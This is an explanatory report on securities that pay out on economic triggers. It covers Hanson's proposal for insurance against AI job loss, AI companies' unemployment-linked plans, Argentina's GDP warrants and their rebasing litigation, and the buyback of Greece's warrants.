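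Suppose a unit costs $100 and the right that pays after mass job loss costs $5. A worker who spends $500 gets 100 of these rights. If robots take most jobs, the worker receives 100 units of the fund, which would have cost $10,000 when the worker bought the rights. An investor who thinks the event unlikely, or who does not depend on wages, might buy the other right for $95. The investor gets nothing if the event happens, but if the deadline passes without it, the investor gets a full unit, which is worth about 5% more than if the $95 had gone directly into the fund.

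Enforcement should be much easier than under the Windfall Clause because the assets are there from the start. A bank or other custodian could hold the units and would only have to deliver them to one group or the other. If it refused, the holders could sue for those specific assets without having to prove what a company had earned or where it had moved its technology. The remaining risk is a dispute about whether the event has happened. Government statisticians publish participation rates, but Hanson does not say who would make the final decision.

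The payout also grows with the fund, so workers would share in a boom that raised the value of its assets. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk costs about $300 a year. At those odds, $300 buys fund units worth $30,000, or one year's wages. Workers who expected to lose their income permanently would need many times more coverage, unless the units multiplied in value.

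The proposed trigger would miss a lot of hardship. The US participation rate, now a little above 60%, could fall by half without any payout. People who lose their jobs still count as participating while they look for work, so mass unemployment might not meet the trigger until most of the jobless had stopped looking. A fall spread over 15 years might not meet it either.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replied that society would suffer less if more people were insured. Regulations might also prevent the sale of such rights to ordinary workers, and Hanson expects that dealing with them would be most of the work. There is little sign of demand, and Hanson has promoted the idea for years without persuading anyone who worries about AI to set it up. He now suggests that technology companies could buy the rights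 for their employees, and cities could buy them for their residents.

### Unemployment as a trigger

Some of the most prominent proposals of 2026 have no trigger, including the 5% stake that OpenAI discussed with the US government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that every leading AI company give the same share to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

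Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, published a plan that recommends different government responses if US unemployment reaches 5%, 10% or an "unprecedented" level (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys*). At the third level, the options include a basic income, public wealth funds and ways of sharing company equity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains.

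Unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published the plan in June, so an ordinary recession could easily push it past 5% even if AI had no effect on jobs. The third level has no number, so it would be useless as a trigger in a contract. The federal government would owe the support, and its own statisticians already measure unemployment. But the plan is closer to a promise than to a contingent claim, because nobody would have a right to be paid unless Congress passed a law, and a later Congress could repeal it.

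The unemployment rate also has the opposite flaw to Hanson's measure. It counts only people looking for work, so it falls when they give up, even if no jobs have returned. The share of adults who have a job would avoid both problems, and official statistics already include it.

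## Argentina's GDP warrants: their terms and what they paid

The best evidence of how securities that pay out on fast growth perform comes from those issued by governments. Argentina issued GDP warrants in 2005 and 2010 to creditors who had accepted large losses on their bonds. The economy then grew much faster than either side had forecast, and the warrants paid about $10 billion.

### Two forecasts of Argentina's growth

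In December 2001, Argentina announced that it would stop payments on more than $80 billion of debt, then the largest government default in history. A depression followed, and by mid-2002 the debt exceeded 130% of GDP. The government planned to replace the old bonds with new ones it could afford, so it needed a forecast of economic growth.

The judgment in a later London lawsuit, *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023), quotes two of the officials who worked on the plan. Guillermo Nielsen, the finance secretary who led the restructuring, wanted to avoid promising more than Argentina could pay. In September 2003, he told investors in Dubai to expect growth of 3.8% a year until 2009 and 3% after that. Sebastián Katz, who supervised the economic modelling from early 2004, considered 3% a reasonable upper limit for a long-term commitment. Argentina had averaged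 about 3% over the twentieth century, and less in its last 25 years.

Some creditors believed that Argentina's economy could grow by 4.5% or 5% a year, and that it could therefore pay them more. Over 30 years, an economy becomes 2.4 times as large at 3% growth and 4.3 times as large at 5%, so the two sides disagreed widely about what Argentina could afford. The warrant would pay only if growth beat the government's forecast, so neither side had to accept the other's. Katz described the idea as similar to equity, but could not remember whether the government or one of its banks had proposed it.

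Both officials testified for Argentina about 18 years after these events, in a case where the 3% figure mattered. Picken still found them impressive witnesses, and the growth path the government published in 2005 matches their account.

The Republic of Argentina's *Prospectus Supplement* of January 2005 invited creditors to exchange old bonds with claims of $81.8 billion for new bonds, each with a warrant attached. Holders of about 76% of the old debt accepted, and a second exchange in 2010 raised the total to over 91%. The warrants separated from the bonds after 180 days and then traded on their own. Argentina issued them in dollars, euros, pesos and yen, under several countries' laws but on nearly the same terms.

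Each warrant's notional equaled the claim the creditor had given up. For example, a creditor who exchanged $100 of claims for the "discount" bond got $33.70 of new principal and a warrant with a notional of $100.

### When the warrants pay

The terms list a "base case" GDP for every year from 2005 to 2034, in 1993 prices. The third column below is the growth rate these figures imply.

| Year | Base-case GDP (billions of 1993 pesos) | Base-case growth |
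|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 287.0 | 4.3% |
| 2006 | 297.2 | 3.6% |
| 2009 | 328.0 | 3.3% |
| 2012 | 361.1 | 3.3% |
| 2013 | 372.8 | 3.2% |
| 2015 | 395.6 | 3.0% |
| 2034 | 693.6 | 3.0% |

Argentina owes a payment for a given year only if its GDP that year was above the base case and grew faster than in the base case. The payment is due on 15 December of the following year. A warrant expires in December 2035, or earlier if its total payments reach 48% of its notional.

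The first drafts contained only the condition on the level of GDP. According to Picken, the negotiators added the growth condition when they saw that a level test alone could require payments in years of slow growth. In 2012, GDP was about 30% above the base case, but Argentina owed nothing under the growth condition because the economy grew by only 1.9%, less than the required 3.3%.

Growth determines whether Argentina pays, but the size of the payment depends on the whole gap between GDP and the base case. If all creditors had accepted the exchange, the warrants would have paid 5% of that gap. At that rate, if GDP rose 20% above the base case in a few good early years and then grew only slightly faster than 3% a year, Argentina would owe about 0.8% of GDP every year until total payments reached the cap or the warrants expired, which could take decades.

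### From published GDP to a payment

The amount by which GDP exceeds the base case, converted to current prices, is called "excess GDP". For the dollar warrants, the formula is:

payment per $1 of notional = 5% × excess GDP ÷ 81.8 ÷ pesos per dollar

Excess GDP is in billions of pesos, and 81.8 is the old debt in billions of dollars. Because the formula divides by all the old debt, creditors who accepted the exchange did not receive the share of those who refused. Holders of 76% of the debt accepted, so Argentina owed 3.8% of excess GDP instead of 5%.

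The investment fund Aurelius Capital Master (2019) applied the formula to 2013 in a court complaint. Argentina rejected the claim, but the figures show how the formula works. Aurelius converted the first two figures to 2004 prices, which does not change the result.

| Step | 2013 |
|---|---|
| GDP in 1993 prices | 491.3 billion pesos |
| Base-case GDP in 1993 prices | 372.8 billion pesos |
| Part of GDP above the base case | 24.1% |
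| GDP in current prices | 3,339.6 billion pesos |
| Excess GDP (24.1% of the line above) | 805.9 billion pesos |
| 5% of excess GDP | 40.3 billion pesos |
| Payment per $1 of notional, in pesos (divide by 81.8) | 0.493 pesos |
| Payment per $1 of notional, in dollars (divide by 6.414) | $0.0768 |

Aurelius put growth at 4.9%, well above the required 3.2%. At that rate, a holder would have received $7.68 per $100 of notional, and the dollar warrants under New York law would have cost Argentina $1.32 billion. Argentina instead used a newer statistical series, in which growth was lower, and paid nothing. This led to several lawsuits and to the award described in Brattle's *Bondholders Awarded €1.33 billion in GDP-Linked Securities Dispute with Argentina*.

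The all-or-nothing growth condition made this disagreement very expensive. For 2013, Argentina would have owed nothing if growth was 3.2%, but more than $1 billion on the New York dollar warrants alone if it was 3.3%. If payments had started small and risen gradually with growth above the threshold, a small change in the statistics would have changed the amount owed much less.

The government does not seem to have prepared investors for payments of this size. In the prospectus's example, GDP in 2009 is 2% above the base case and the warrant pays $0.29 per $100. Aurelius's figure for 2013 is 27 times as much, mostly because the gap between GDP and the base case was 17 times as large.

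The rest comes from the exchange rate. In the example, Argentine prices double after 1993 while the price of a dollar triples, so each extra peso of output, in 1993 prices, counts as $0.67. By 2013, Argentine prices had risen to 6.8 times their 1993 level and the price of a dollar to 6.4 times, so each peso counted as $1.06. A country whose currency strengthens in real terms therefore owes more dollars for the same extra output.

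Inflation had an even larger effect on the peso warrants. Their formula uses a fixed exchange rate from the end of 2003, so payments rise with Argentine prices while the cap stays at 48 pesos per 100. A cap in an inflating currency therefore protects the issuer much better than the same cap in dollars. By Aurelius's figures, a peso warrant would have paid 16.9 pesos per 100 for 2013, more than a third of its lifetime maximum. An analyst quoted in El Cronista's *Por temor a que el PBI se revise a la baja*, about two years after the change of statistics, said investors had expected one more payment to end the peso series.

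### What Argentina paid

The first payment, in December 2006, was about $0.60 per $100 of notional. The payment for 2006, when the economy grew by 8.5%, came a year later. Ámbito (2007) gave the official figure for the dollar warrants as $1.318 per $100, and El Cronista's *Llega el pago 2007 del cupón atado al PIB* (2007) put the total for all series at just over $810 million. Analysts quoted in the El Cronista article expected $2.20 per $100 for 2007 and $3.20 for 2008.

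Argentina paid for every year from 2005 to 2011 except 2009, when growth was 0.85%. The six payments came to about $2.9 billion on the New York dollar warrants, according to Aurelius, and about $10 billion across all the series, according to Picken. The $2.9 billion was a little over a third of the maximum for the New York warrants. Aurelius believed that Argentine state bodies had come to own a substantial portion of these warrants. If so, part of any later payment would return to the government.

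The warrants paid nothing for 2012, and growth was also too slow for a payment in some later years. The Republic of Argentina (2016) announced that it owed nothing that year because growth in 2015 had not exceeded the base-case rate, and the Republic of Argentina (2018) gave the same reason for 2017.

Payments fell due almost a year after the end of the year they were based on, so they did not always come in good times. Argentina paid for 2008's growth in December 2009, after a year in which the economy had hardly grown, and paid for 2011's growth in December 2012, after another weak year. It paid nothing in December 2010, although growth that year was fast enough to trigger a payment in 2011. The statistics office published full-year GDP in late March, so an earlier payment date was possible and would have reduced the problem.

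### What investors thought the warrants were worth

If investors expect a warrant to pay $100 in ten years but will pay only $12 for it now, they are demanding a return of about 24% a year. That return includes the interest on a safe bond and compensation for the risk of default. The rest is the extra return they want for holding a warrant instead of an ordinary Argentine bond.

IMF economists Ricci, Chamon and Costa (2008) estimated this remainder in *Is There a Novelty Premium on New Financial Instruments?* by simulating many possible paths for the economy and calculating what the warrants would pay on each. They found that the extra return fell by about six percentage points between December 2005 and July 2007. They suggested that much of it was a "novelty premium", which investors demand for an unfamiliar security and give up once they understand it.

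Igan, Kim and Levy (2022), in *The Premia on State-Contingent Sovereign Debt Instruments*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2020. The table gives their estimates for the years when Argentina was making payments, in percentage points a year above the safe interest rate.

| Year | For holding a warrant | For default risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16.2 | 3.4 | 19.6 |
| 2006 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
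| 2007 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| 2008 | 16.4 | 12.0 | 28.4 |
| 2009 | 7.0 | 23.2 | 30.2 |
| 2010 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 33.3 |
| 2011 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 16.2 |
| 2012 | 8.6 | 11.9 | 20.5 |

These rates greatly affect the price. With a safe interest rate of 4%, an expected payment of $100 ten years away would be worth about $12 at the 2005 rate, $23 at the 2007 rate and $4 at the 2010 rate. Early buyers therefore gained during the boom both from larger expected payments and from other investors' growing willingness to pay for each expected dollar. In November 2007, Ámbito put the coming payment at about 14% of the warrants' market value, which implies a price of roughly 9 or 10 per 100 of notional.

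Novelty does not easily explain why the extra return rose again in 2008 and 2010. Igan and colleagues also found no early decline in the extra return on the Greek and Ukrainian warrants. They propose that investors distrust their own growth forecasts and discount a warrant most heavily when growth is close to the threshold, because a small forecasting error can then make the difference between receiving a payment and receiving nothing. If that is right, a warrant whose payments rose gradually with growth would have sold for more.

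Their estimates are uncertain because the extra return is whatever the model leaves unexplained, so it includes any error in the growth forecasts or in the measure of default risk. From 2013 to 2015 the estimated extra return was negative, which would mean that investors preferred a risky and disputed warrant to an ordinary bond. The evidence for a large discount at the start is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it.

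### Did Argentina give away too much?

In early 2008, Ámbito (2008) criticised the warrants' enormous cost and named Nielsen and the former economy minister, Roberto Lavagna, as their creators. Aurelius, which wanted to be paid, argued that even the maximum payout would be smaller than the losses creditors had accepted. The terms support this for the discount bond, whose buyers gave up about $66 of principal per $100 of claims, while the New York dollar warrants had paid about $17 by the end of 2012 and could never pay more than $48.

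But this comparison only shows that the restructuring still saved Argentina money. The government probably didn't get much in return for the warrants. At the 2005 rates, investors valued an expected $100 in ten years at $12 if it came from a warrant and at $49 if it came from an ordinary Argentine bond. A slightly higher interest rate on the new bonds might have persuaded as many creditors at a lower expected cost. That is uncertain, because some creditors may have accepted the exchange because the warrant gave them a share in the recovery.

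The government's forecast was also far too low, and so was the creditors'. From the 2004 level assumed in the terms, official GDP grew by an average of 6.9% a year until 2012. If it had grown by 5% a year, as the most optimistic creditors predicted, GDP in 2012 would have been about 46 billion pesos (in 1993 prices) above the base case, instead of the actual 107 billion.

Much of this growth was a recovery from the depression. Katz testified that the government expected faster growth in the first years, yet the base case assumed growth of only 4.3% in 2005 and 3.6% in 2006. Because the payments depend on the level of GDP, these low early forecasts raised every later payment. A base case 10% higher throughout would have reduced the payment that Aurelius calculated for 2013 by about 31%.

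Argentina may also have paid for growth that never happened. The IMF came to believe that the official statistics overstated GDP, and private analysts' estimates were much lower. Exaggerating growth normally makes a government look better, but when it has GDP warrants outstanding, it also increases what the government owes their holders.

The payments were still affordable. Even with full participation, Argentina would have kept 95 of every 100 pesos of output above the base case, and the payment Aurelius claimed for 2013 would have cost roughly 1% of GDP across all the series. The government's mistake was to offer a share of the recovery based on a forecast that left out most of it, with no annual limit on what it could owe except the amount remaining under the lifetime cap.

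## The lawsuits over Argentina's growth figures

In December 2014, Argentina announced that it owed nothing on its GDP warrants for 2013, and investors sued in London and New York. The London courts ruled that Argentina owed €1.33 billion on the euro warrants, but the holders' trustee has collected less than a quarter of that. In New York, funds that owned dollar warrants on nearly the same terms lost because they had not followed the contract's rules for going to court.

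### How new prices lowered growth

Real GDP measures each year's production at the prices of a fixed base year, and those prices determine how much each product counts. Suppose a country produces only phones and wheat, and phone output rises by 10% while the wheat harvest stays the same. If phones make up half of output at base-year prices, the economy grows by 5%. If statisticians switch to a newer base year, which is called rebasing, and phones are cheaper in that year and make up a fifth of output, the same economy grows by only 2%. International guidelines recommend rebasing every five to ten years, and an economy that AI was changing quickly might need it more often.

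Argentina's base year was still 1993 when it issued the first warrants in 2005, so both sides could expect the base year to change before the warrants expired. Work on the new base year was slow, according to Picken, the High Court judge in the London case. INDEC, the national statistics office, had collected the 2004 economic census on paper and needed until the end of 2008 to digitise and check it. By then international standards had changed, and a survey of household incomes was so out of date that INDEC had to repeat it.

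The IMF blamed the outdated method for overstated GDP figures, and in June 2011 it told Argentina to move the base year from 1993 to 2004. After Argentina missed several deadlines, the IMF formally censured it in February 2013 and warned that it could lose access to IMF loans. INDEC published the first new GDP figures on 27 March 2014, just before the final deadline at the end of that month.

The new figures put growth in 2013 at 2.93%, below the 3.22% implied by the warrants' base-case table, so the economy ministry decided that no payment was due. A few months before the rebasing, the ministry had set aside money for a payment, based on forecasts in 1993 prices. INDEC stopped publishing GDP in those prices after the third quarter of 2013. According to the Court of Appeal judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Popplewell, 2024), the fourth-quarter figures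 were available. Using a monthly activity index to estimate the missing quarter gives growth of 4.9% in 1993 prices.

Rebasing produced similar gaps in other years. Growth in 2008 was 6.76% in 1993 prices and 3.10% in 2004 prices. The base case required 3.3% that year, so if Argentina had rebased earlier and interpreted the warrants as it later did, it would have avoided the 2008 payment too. Rebasing can also help the holders by raising measured growth. In another example from the case, the economy shrank 0.2% in 1956 measured in 1950 prices but grew 2.8% in 1960 prices.

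None of these figures is the only correct one. Popplewell points out that a government has considerable choice over what GDP includes, when to rebase it and which base year to use. Unlike Grenada's hurricane clause, Argentina's warrants relied on a statistic that the debtor itself produced.

### One clause, two readings

If the base year changed, a clause called the Adjustment Provision required multiplying the base-case GDP for each year by a fraction. The fraction was actual GDP "for such Reference Year" in the new prices, divided by actual GDP for such year in 1993 prices. The two sides disagreed about which year "such" referred to.

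The holders argued that it was the year whose payment was being calculated, so that Argentina had to work out a new fraction every year:

adjusted base case = original base case × (that year's GDP in new prices ÷ that year's GDP in 1993 prices)

Suppose the original base case is 100 and actual GDP in 1993 prices is 110. If GDP in the new prices is 220, the base case is multiplied by 220/110 and becomes 200, so GDP is still 10% above it. The new GDP figure appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, whatever its value, and the same happens when growth rates are compared. A warrant therefore pays after a rebasing only if it would have paid under the old prices.

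Argentina argued for a single fraction, calculated from 2012 and applied to every later year until the next rebasing. Multiplying the whole base-case path by the same number leaves the required growth rates unchanged. The table shows how the two readings apply to 2013.

| Method | Actual growth | Required growth |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, entirely in 1993 prices | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Holders' reading, in 2004 prices | 2.9% | 1.3% |
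| Argentina's reading, in 2004 prices | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Both readings have awkward consequences. On the holders' reading, Argentina has to keep calculating GDP in 1993 prices until the warrants expire in 2035, and the experts agreed that no statistics office had ever done anything like it. If GDP grew by 4% in the old prices but was in recession in the new ones, Argentina would owe a payment during the recession. The required growth rate would also depend on that year's GDP, so nobody would know it in advance.

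Argentina's reading is more convenient, but it compares growth in new prices with a threshold set in old ones. It also makes every later payment depend on the year used for the fraction. If GDP in new prices is 1.8 times the old figure in one year and 1.9 times in the next, using the second year permanently raises the base case by more than 5%. The government decides when to rebase, so it could pick a year that suited it. The holders pointed out that early writing on GDP-linked securities had warned about this kind of manipulation and suggested that countries could be required to maintain the old series.

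### How the London courts decided

Picken ruled for the holders in April 2023, mainly because of the wording of the clause, which applies the fraction to each year's own GDP and always uses 1993 prices in the denominator. The clause mentions no special year for calculating a permanent fraction, and Argentina's expert on GDP-linked securities accepted that the wording did not help to identify one. Argentina had to propose adding several phrases to the clause to spell out its reading.

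English courts can correct a contract in this way only if both the mistake and the correction are obvious, and Picken found that neither was. The holders' reading made reasonable economic sense because it compared figures measured on the same basis, and Argentina's method was only one of several alternatives the parties could have chosen. Argentina's fallback argument accepted a new fraction every year but replaced GDP in 1993 prices with the new GDP figure adjusted for inflation, and Picken called it "hopeless".

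Argentina had better evidence about what its officials had intended with their 3% growth forecast, but Picken gave it little weight. Neither the warrants nor the 2005 prospectus mentioned a fixed percentage, and the base-case table listed amounts in 1993 pesos. An investor who bought a warrant on the stock exchange five years later could not have known what the ministry's economists intended, so it seems right that only the published terms counted. One worked example of a payment after a rebasing would probably have prevented the dispute.

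Three Court of Appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision in June 2024. They found that Argentina's arguments about the economic consequences did "not come close" to showing that the holders' reading was absurd or irrational, according to *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities linked to Argentina’s gross* (2024), published by 39 Essex Chambers, the chambers of one of the holders' barristers. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal that October, which made the judgment final.

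The holders also alleged that Argentina acted in bad faith when it produced the March 2014 figures. The High Court did not decide this. Since the holders had already won on the meaning of the clause, Picken thought it unnecessary and undesirable to rule on such a serious accusation against a sovereign state.

The evidence is mixed on whether Argentina acted in good faith. The ministry had expected to pay, and INDEC stopped publishing the old series one quarter before it would have shown full-year growth well above the threshold. But the IMF had asked for a 2004 base year almost three years earlier, and ending an old series after a rebasing is standard practice. In 2016, under a new government, INDEC lowered its estimate of 2013 growth further, to 2.3%. This makes it less likely that anyone had lowered the original estimate to avoid a payment, but it doesn't show whether the ministry adopted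 its reading of the clause honestly.

Under the terms, the ministry's calculations bind the holders unless there was bad faith, wilful misconduct or an obvious error. The holders won by disputing what the contract meant. Investors who accepted the contract's meaning but distrusted the GDP figures would have a much harder case, because they would have to prove one of those three things.

### The missing figures for later years

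When the holders won, Argentina was no longer publishing the figures the formula needed. In June 2023, Picken ordered it to produce GDP figures in 1993 prices for every year from 2014 onwards, using a method "as close as possible" to the one INDEC had used for 2006 to 2012. INDEC has since published figures up to 2024, and based on them Argentina owes nothing for any of these years.

In Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026), which they filed with the High Court in March, the holders dispute the new series. The notice presents only their side, but some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. Amounts below are in billions of 1993 pesos.

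| Year and source | GDP |
|---|---|
| 2012, as INDEC originally published it | 468.3 |
| 2013, as the High Court found | 491.3 |
| 2013, in the new series | 429.2 |
| 2023, in the new series | 431.8 |

Combined with the original figure for 2012, the new series implies that the economy shrank by more than 8% in 2013. Argentina has never claimed to have had such a recession. INDEC had already published figures for the first three quarters of 2013 in the old series, so the whole fall would have had to happen in the fourth quarter, with output 49% lower than a year earlier.

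The starting point matters because the base case kept rising by 3% a year while Argentina's economy hardly grew. In INDEC's new figures, GDP grew fast enough for a payment in 2021 and 2022, but its level was too low. If the series started from the court's figure for 2013, GDP in every later year would be about 14% higher, enough to exceed the base case in both years.

The holders also claim a payment for 2017, but that claim looks weaker. Growth that year was just below the required 3% in the new series, and they rely on a private index to show that it was higher. The firm that produces the index employs an economist who testified for them at the trial.

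According to the holders, Argentina's lawyers replied that the old method had overstated growth and that the new one was the most accurate available. They declined to hand over several parts of the calculation, calling them "internal working files". Accuracy is a weak defence, because the order was to reproduce the old method as closely as possible, including its faults. It may still be impossible to know what that method would have shown in 2022, because INDEC abandoned it eight years earlier and some of the data it needed may never have been collected.

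The holders have asked the court to decide what Argentina owes for these years, or to award damages instead. They proposed a hearing of up to ten days, after Argentina discloses its documents and experts on both sides estimate the missing figures. A contract could avoid much of this process by naming an independent body to make the calculation if the issuer stops publishing the statistic.

### Who could sue in New York

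The New York cases concerned the same missing payment for 2013. Aurelius and other hedge funds sued over dollar warrants, but a federal judge dismissed their suit in 2024 because they had not met the contract's conditions for legal action, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026). One condition required holders of at least 25% of the warrants to first ask the trustee in writing to act. The trustee is the institution that may enforce the contract on behalf of all holders.

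Bond contracts often contain such a rule. It stops one investor from starting a lawsuit that most others don't want, and it saves the issuer from fighting the same case many times. But the rule is hard to satisfy when thousands of people own a security. Small investors held 35% or 43.5% of the debt that Argentina restructured, depending on the estimate, and few of them would have had enough money at stake to hire a lawyer.

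The threshold is even harder to reach if Argentine state bodies own many of the New York warrants, as Aurelius believed. If they owned 40%, for example, and the contract counted their holdings towards the total, holders of more than two-fifths of the remaining warrants would have to support the request. Under such a contract, an issuer could make itself harder to sue by buying its own securities.

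Before suing in London, the investors took their claim to the trustee, the Bank of New York Mellon. They then named it as a defendant alongside Argentina. The trustee disputed their right to a judgment of their own, but Picken decided that they could have one for the warrants they owned, and that the trustee would receive the money due to everyone else. Those four investors now own about 46% of the euro warrants, which would easily meet a 25% requirement.

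The New York funds did no better in 2025, but the trustee's claims survived, so holders may still be paid through it. In January 2026, Aurelius and other funds filed a new suit, saying they had now met the conditions, including the 25% request. The new suit may also be too late. New York generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract, and the payment for 2013 was due in December 2014, so the funds may have to show that their first suit preserved the claim. A New York judge also need not follow the London courts' reading of the Adjustment Provision, though two detailed judgments on nearly identical wording should carry some weight.

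### Collecting the award

Picken ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion to the trustee for all holders of the euro warrants, plus €233 million in interest up to the judgment. If a country ignores an order like this, creditors find it much harder to have its assets sold than a company's, because the law protects most property that a government uses for public purposes.

Argentina also had a long record of resisting its creditors. An earlier Court of Appeal ruling in the case, *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Phillips, 2024), describes its disputes with the holdouts, the creditors who had refused the 2005 exchange. One of them won a judgment of about $300 million in New York in 2006, and Argentina fought its enforcement for the next ten years, including in the supreme courts of the US and the UK. In 2012 a US court barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders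 while paying the holdouts nothing, and in 2016 Argentina settled with most of the holdouts.

Phillips had to decide whether Argentina should put up money before it could appeal. Argentina's lawyers promised that it would pay if it lost, but could not say when or how. Phillips noted that Argentina had obeyed the court's orders when it needed to in order to continue the case, and had promptly paid $12.5 million towards the holders' legal costs. But Phillips concluded that there was a "very high risk" that Argentina would pay for its appeals and then refuse to pay the award.

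The appeal could therefore go ahead only if Argentina deposited about €310 million, a fifth of the award and interest. Argentina objected that this equaled 58% of its national budget for drinking water and sewage. Phillips was not persuaded, because Argentina had not said it would take the money from that budget.

The holders succeeded in collecting only the deposit. After the last appeal failed, Argentina had 45 days to pay, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina*. It did not pay, and the trustee received €313.9 million from a letter of credit that a bank had issued as security. Argentina still owed €1.54 billion at the end of June 2025 and about €1.6 billion by March 2026. That is slightly more than the original award and interest, because new interest has exceeded the amount the trustee collected.

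The holders have also asked US courts to recognise the English judgment, according to AllMind, a financial news site. Recognition would let them try to seize Argentine assets in the United States, but they would have to find assets that immunity does not protect. The same report says they accused Argentina of trying to get a $20 billion IMF loan programme by misleading the IMF about its efforts to settle.

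Argentina's wish to borrow abroad again may give the holders more influence than the threat of seizure, since a large unpaid judgment will worry lenders. *Hedge funds urge Argentina to pay US$1.5 billion after IMF deal secured* (Buenos Aires Herald) reported that the holders made this argument when they offered to negotiate after the IMF agreed to the loan, but that the government's lawyers would not say whether it would discuss a payment schedule. In June 2026, Argentina approved a settlement with two funds over older debts. *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente con* (Maza, 2026) reported that the IMF had treated this as a step to complete before talks on the warrants resumed.

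A month later, the government presented its plan for meeting its debts until the end of the presidential term. *La deuda que quedó afuera del programa financiero* (Lippo, 2026) reported that the plan left out the warrant judgment, which the economy minister, Luis Caputo, had described as a legal problem that did not need financing. The analyst Sebastián Maril replied in an interview that a judgment becomes a debt once no appeal is left, and said that the IMF now treated this one as a debt (Noticias y Protagonistas, *Sebastián Maril*, 2026).

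Maril has the better argument. Argentina had told the London court that its law barred it from budgeting for a judgment while an appeal was possible, and an appeal stopped being possible in October 2024. There was no sign of a settlement by early December 2026, almost twelve years after the payment was due.

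## Greece and Ukraine: two governments that retired their GDP warrants early

Argentina still owes a judgment on its GDP warrants. Greece and Ukraine retired theirs in 2025, before very fast growth could make them expensive. Greece used a clause that let it buy back its warrants at their market price, about 0.25% of the notional. Ukraine negotiated an exchange, giving holders $3.5 billion of new bonds for warrants with a notional of $2.6 billion.

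### Greece's warrants and their cap

In March 2012, Greece restructured its debt in an exchange planned for about €206 billion of bonds. The terms appear in the Greek Government Gazette's *Υλοποίηση της τροποποίησης των επιλέξιμων τίτλων και έκδοση νέων τίτλων ομολόγων* (2012). For every €1,000 of old bonds, investors received €315 of new Greek bonds, €150 of notes from the European rescue fund, and a GDP warrant with a notional of €315. The warrants' total notional was €55.8 billion at first and later exceeded €62 billion. No government has issued a larger series of GDP-linked securities, according to *Greece Secures Landmark Ruling in €62 Billion GDP-Linked Securities Case* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Greece.

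The warrants could pay once a year from 2015 until their scheduled expiry in 2042. The Greek Ministry of Finance (2012) announced that they would pay only if nominal GDP exceeded a threshold and real growth exceeded a target. Nominal GDP includes price rises, so inflation could help meet the GDP threshold but not the growth target.

Each payment was capped at 1% of the notional, or about €624 million for the whole series, however fast the economy grew. That is roughly a quarter of 1% of Greece's current output. If output rose tenfold, the largest possible payment would be less than 0.03% of it. The warrants would therefore have given holders almost no share of explosive growth, even if Greece had not bought them back, though they could have paid out in good years.

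The contract also gave Greece a call right, which let it buy any or all of the warrants from January 2020 on 30 to 60 days' notice, whether or not the holders wanted to sell. Greece gave notice on 4 April 2025 and paid on 14 May. The warrants had paid nothing by then, but Filenews' *Greece* (2025) reported that they might start to pay within two years and cost up to €500 million by 2042. Protothema's *Greece goes to UK courts over 2012 warrants with a growth clause* put the financial benefit of buying them early at €219 million.

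### 25 cents for €100 of notional

The price was an average over the 30 trading days before the notice. For each day, Greece took the midpoint between the last bid (the price at which a dealer would buy) and the last ask (the price at which a dealer would sell) on HDAT, the Bank of Greece's electronic bond market. If HDAT had no price on a given day, Greece had to use quotes from three to five European banks.

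The resulting price was €252.28 per 1,000 warrants, according to the High Court judgment in *Hellenic Republic v Wilmington* (Bright, 2026). Reuters' *Greece wins UK ruling on debt warrants buyback over creditor opposition* (2026) and Greek Reporter's *Greece Wins London Ruling on GDP-Linked Warrant Buyback* (2026) described this as just over 25 cents on the euro. At that price, the full series would have cost €15.7 billion.

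The reports were wrong by a factor of 100. A notice to investors from the bank Luminor (2025) gives the price as €0.25228 per €100 of notional, not 25 cents per euro. The higher price would have made no sense, because the warrants had 18 possible payments left, each of at most 1% of notional, and so could never have paid more than 18 cents per euro.

At the correct price, the full series would have cost about €157 million. Greece may have paid less, because the bond database Cbonds lists €62.4 billion as issued but only €15.6 billion as outstanding.

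Even a single payment at the cap would have been four times the call price, so investors must have thought such payments unlikely or demanded a very high return for waiting. The demand for a high return probably explains part of the low price, as it did with Argentina's warrants. An issuer that can buy at the market price benefits from that discount.

### How the High Court ruled

Some holders thought the price was too low. They formed a group that owned more than 40% of the warrants, according to *Greece's Financial Maneuver* (Devdiscourse). Nobody had traded the warrants on HDAT since August 2019, and almost all the quotes there came from the National Bank of Greece and Piraeus Bank. Bloomberg's data service showed higher prices.

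The holders argued that a "Trading Day" had to be a day on which HDAT was open for trading in the warrants themselves, and that the two banks' quotes were not real market prices. If they were right, Greece would have had to use the second pricing method, which required quotes from three banks. Greece would have failed to meet that requirement on most days because it had quotes from only two.

Bright ruled for Greece in May 2026. The contract defined a trading day as one on which HDAT was open, and did not mention trading in the warrants. The banks' quotes were binding, so an investor could have sold to them at the bid or bought from them at the ask, though only outside HDAT.

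The contract also defined "Market Price" as whatever the formula produced, so even conclusive proof that the warrants were trading for more would have made no difference. The London courts had read the wording of Argentina's warrants just as strictly, although in that case the strict reading favoured the holders.

Greece probably did not pay much less than other buyers. Peter Charles, a bond trader who gave expert evidence, compared the call price with confirmed trades in the warrants. Some trades were above the call price and some below, and all were between HDAT's bid and ask. Nobody challenged his evidence in court, so it deserves a little less weight than it would after a contested trial. But completed trades are still a better guide to the market than the Bloomberg quotes, which Charles considered unreliable.

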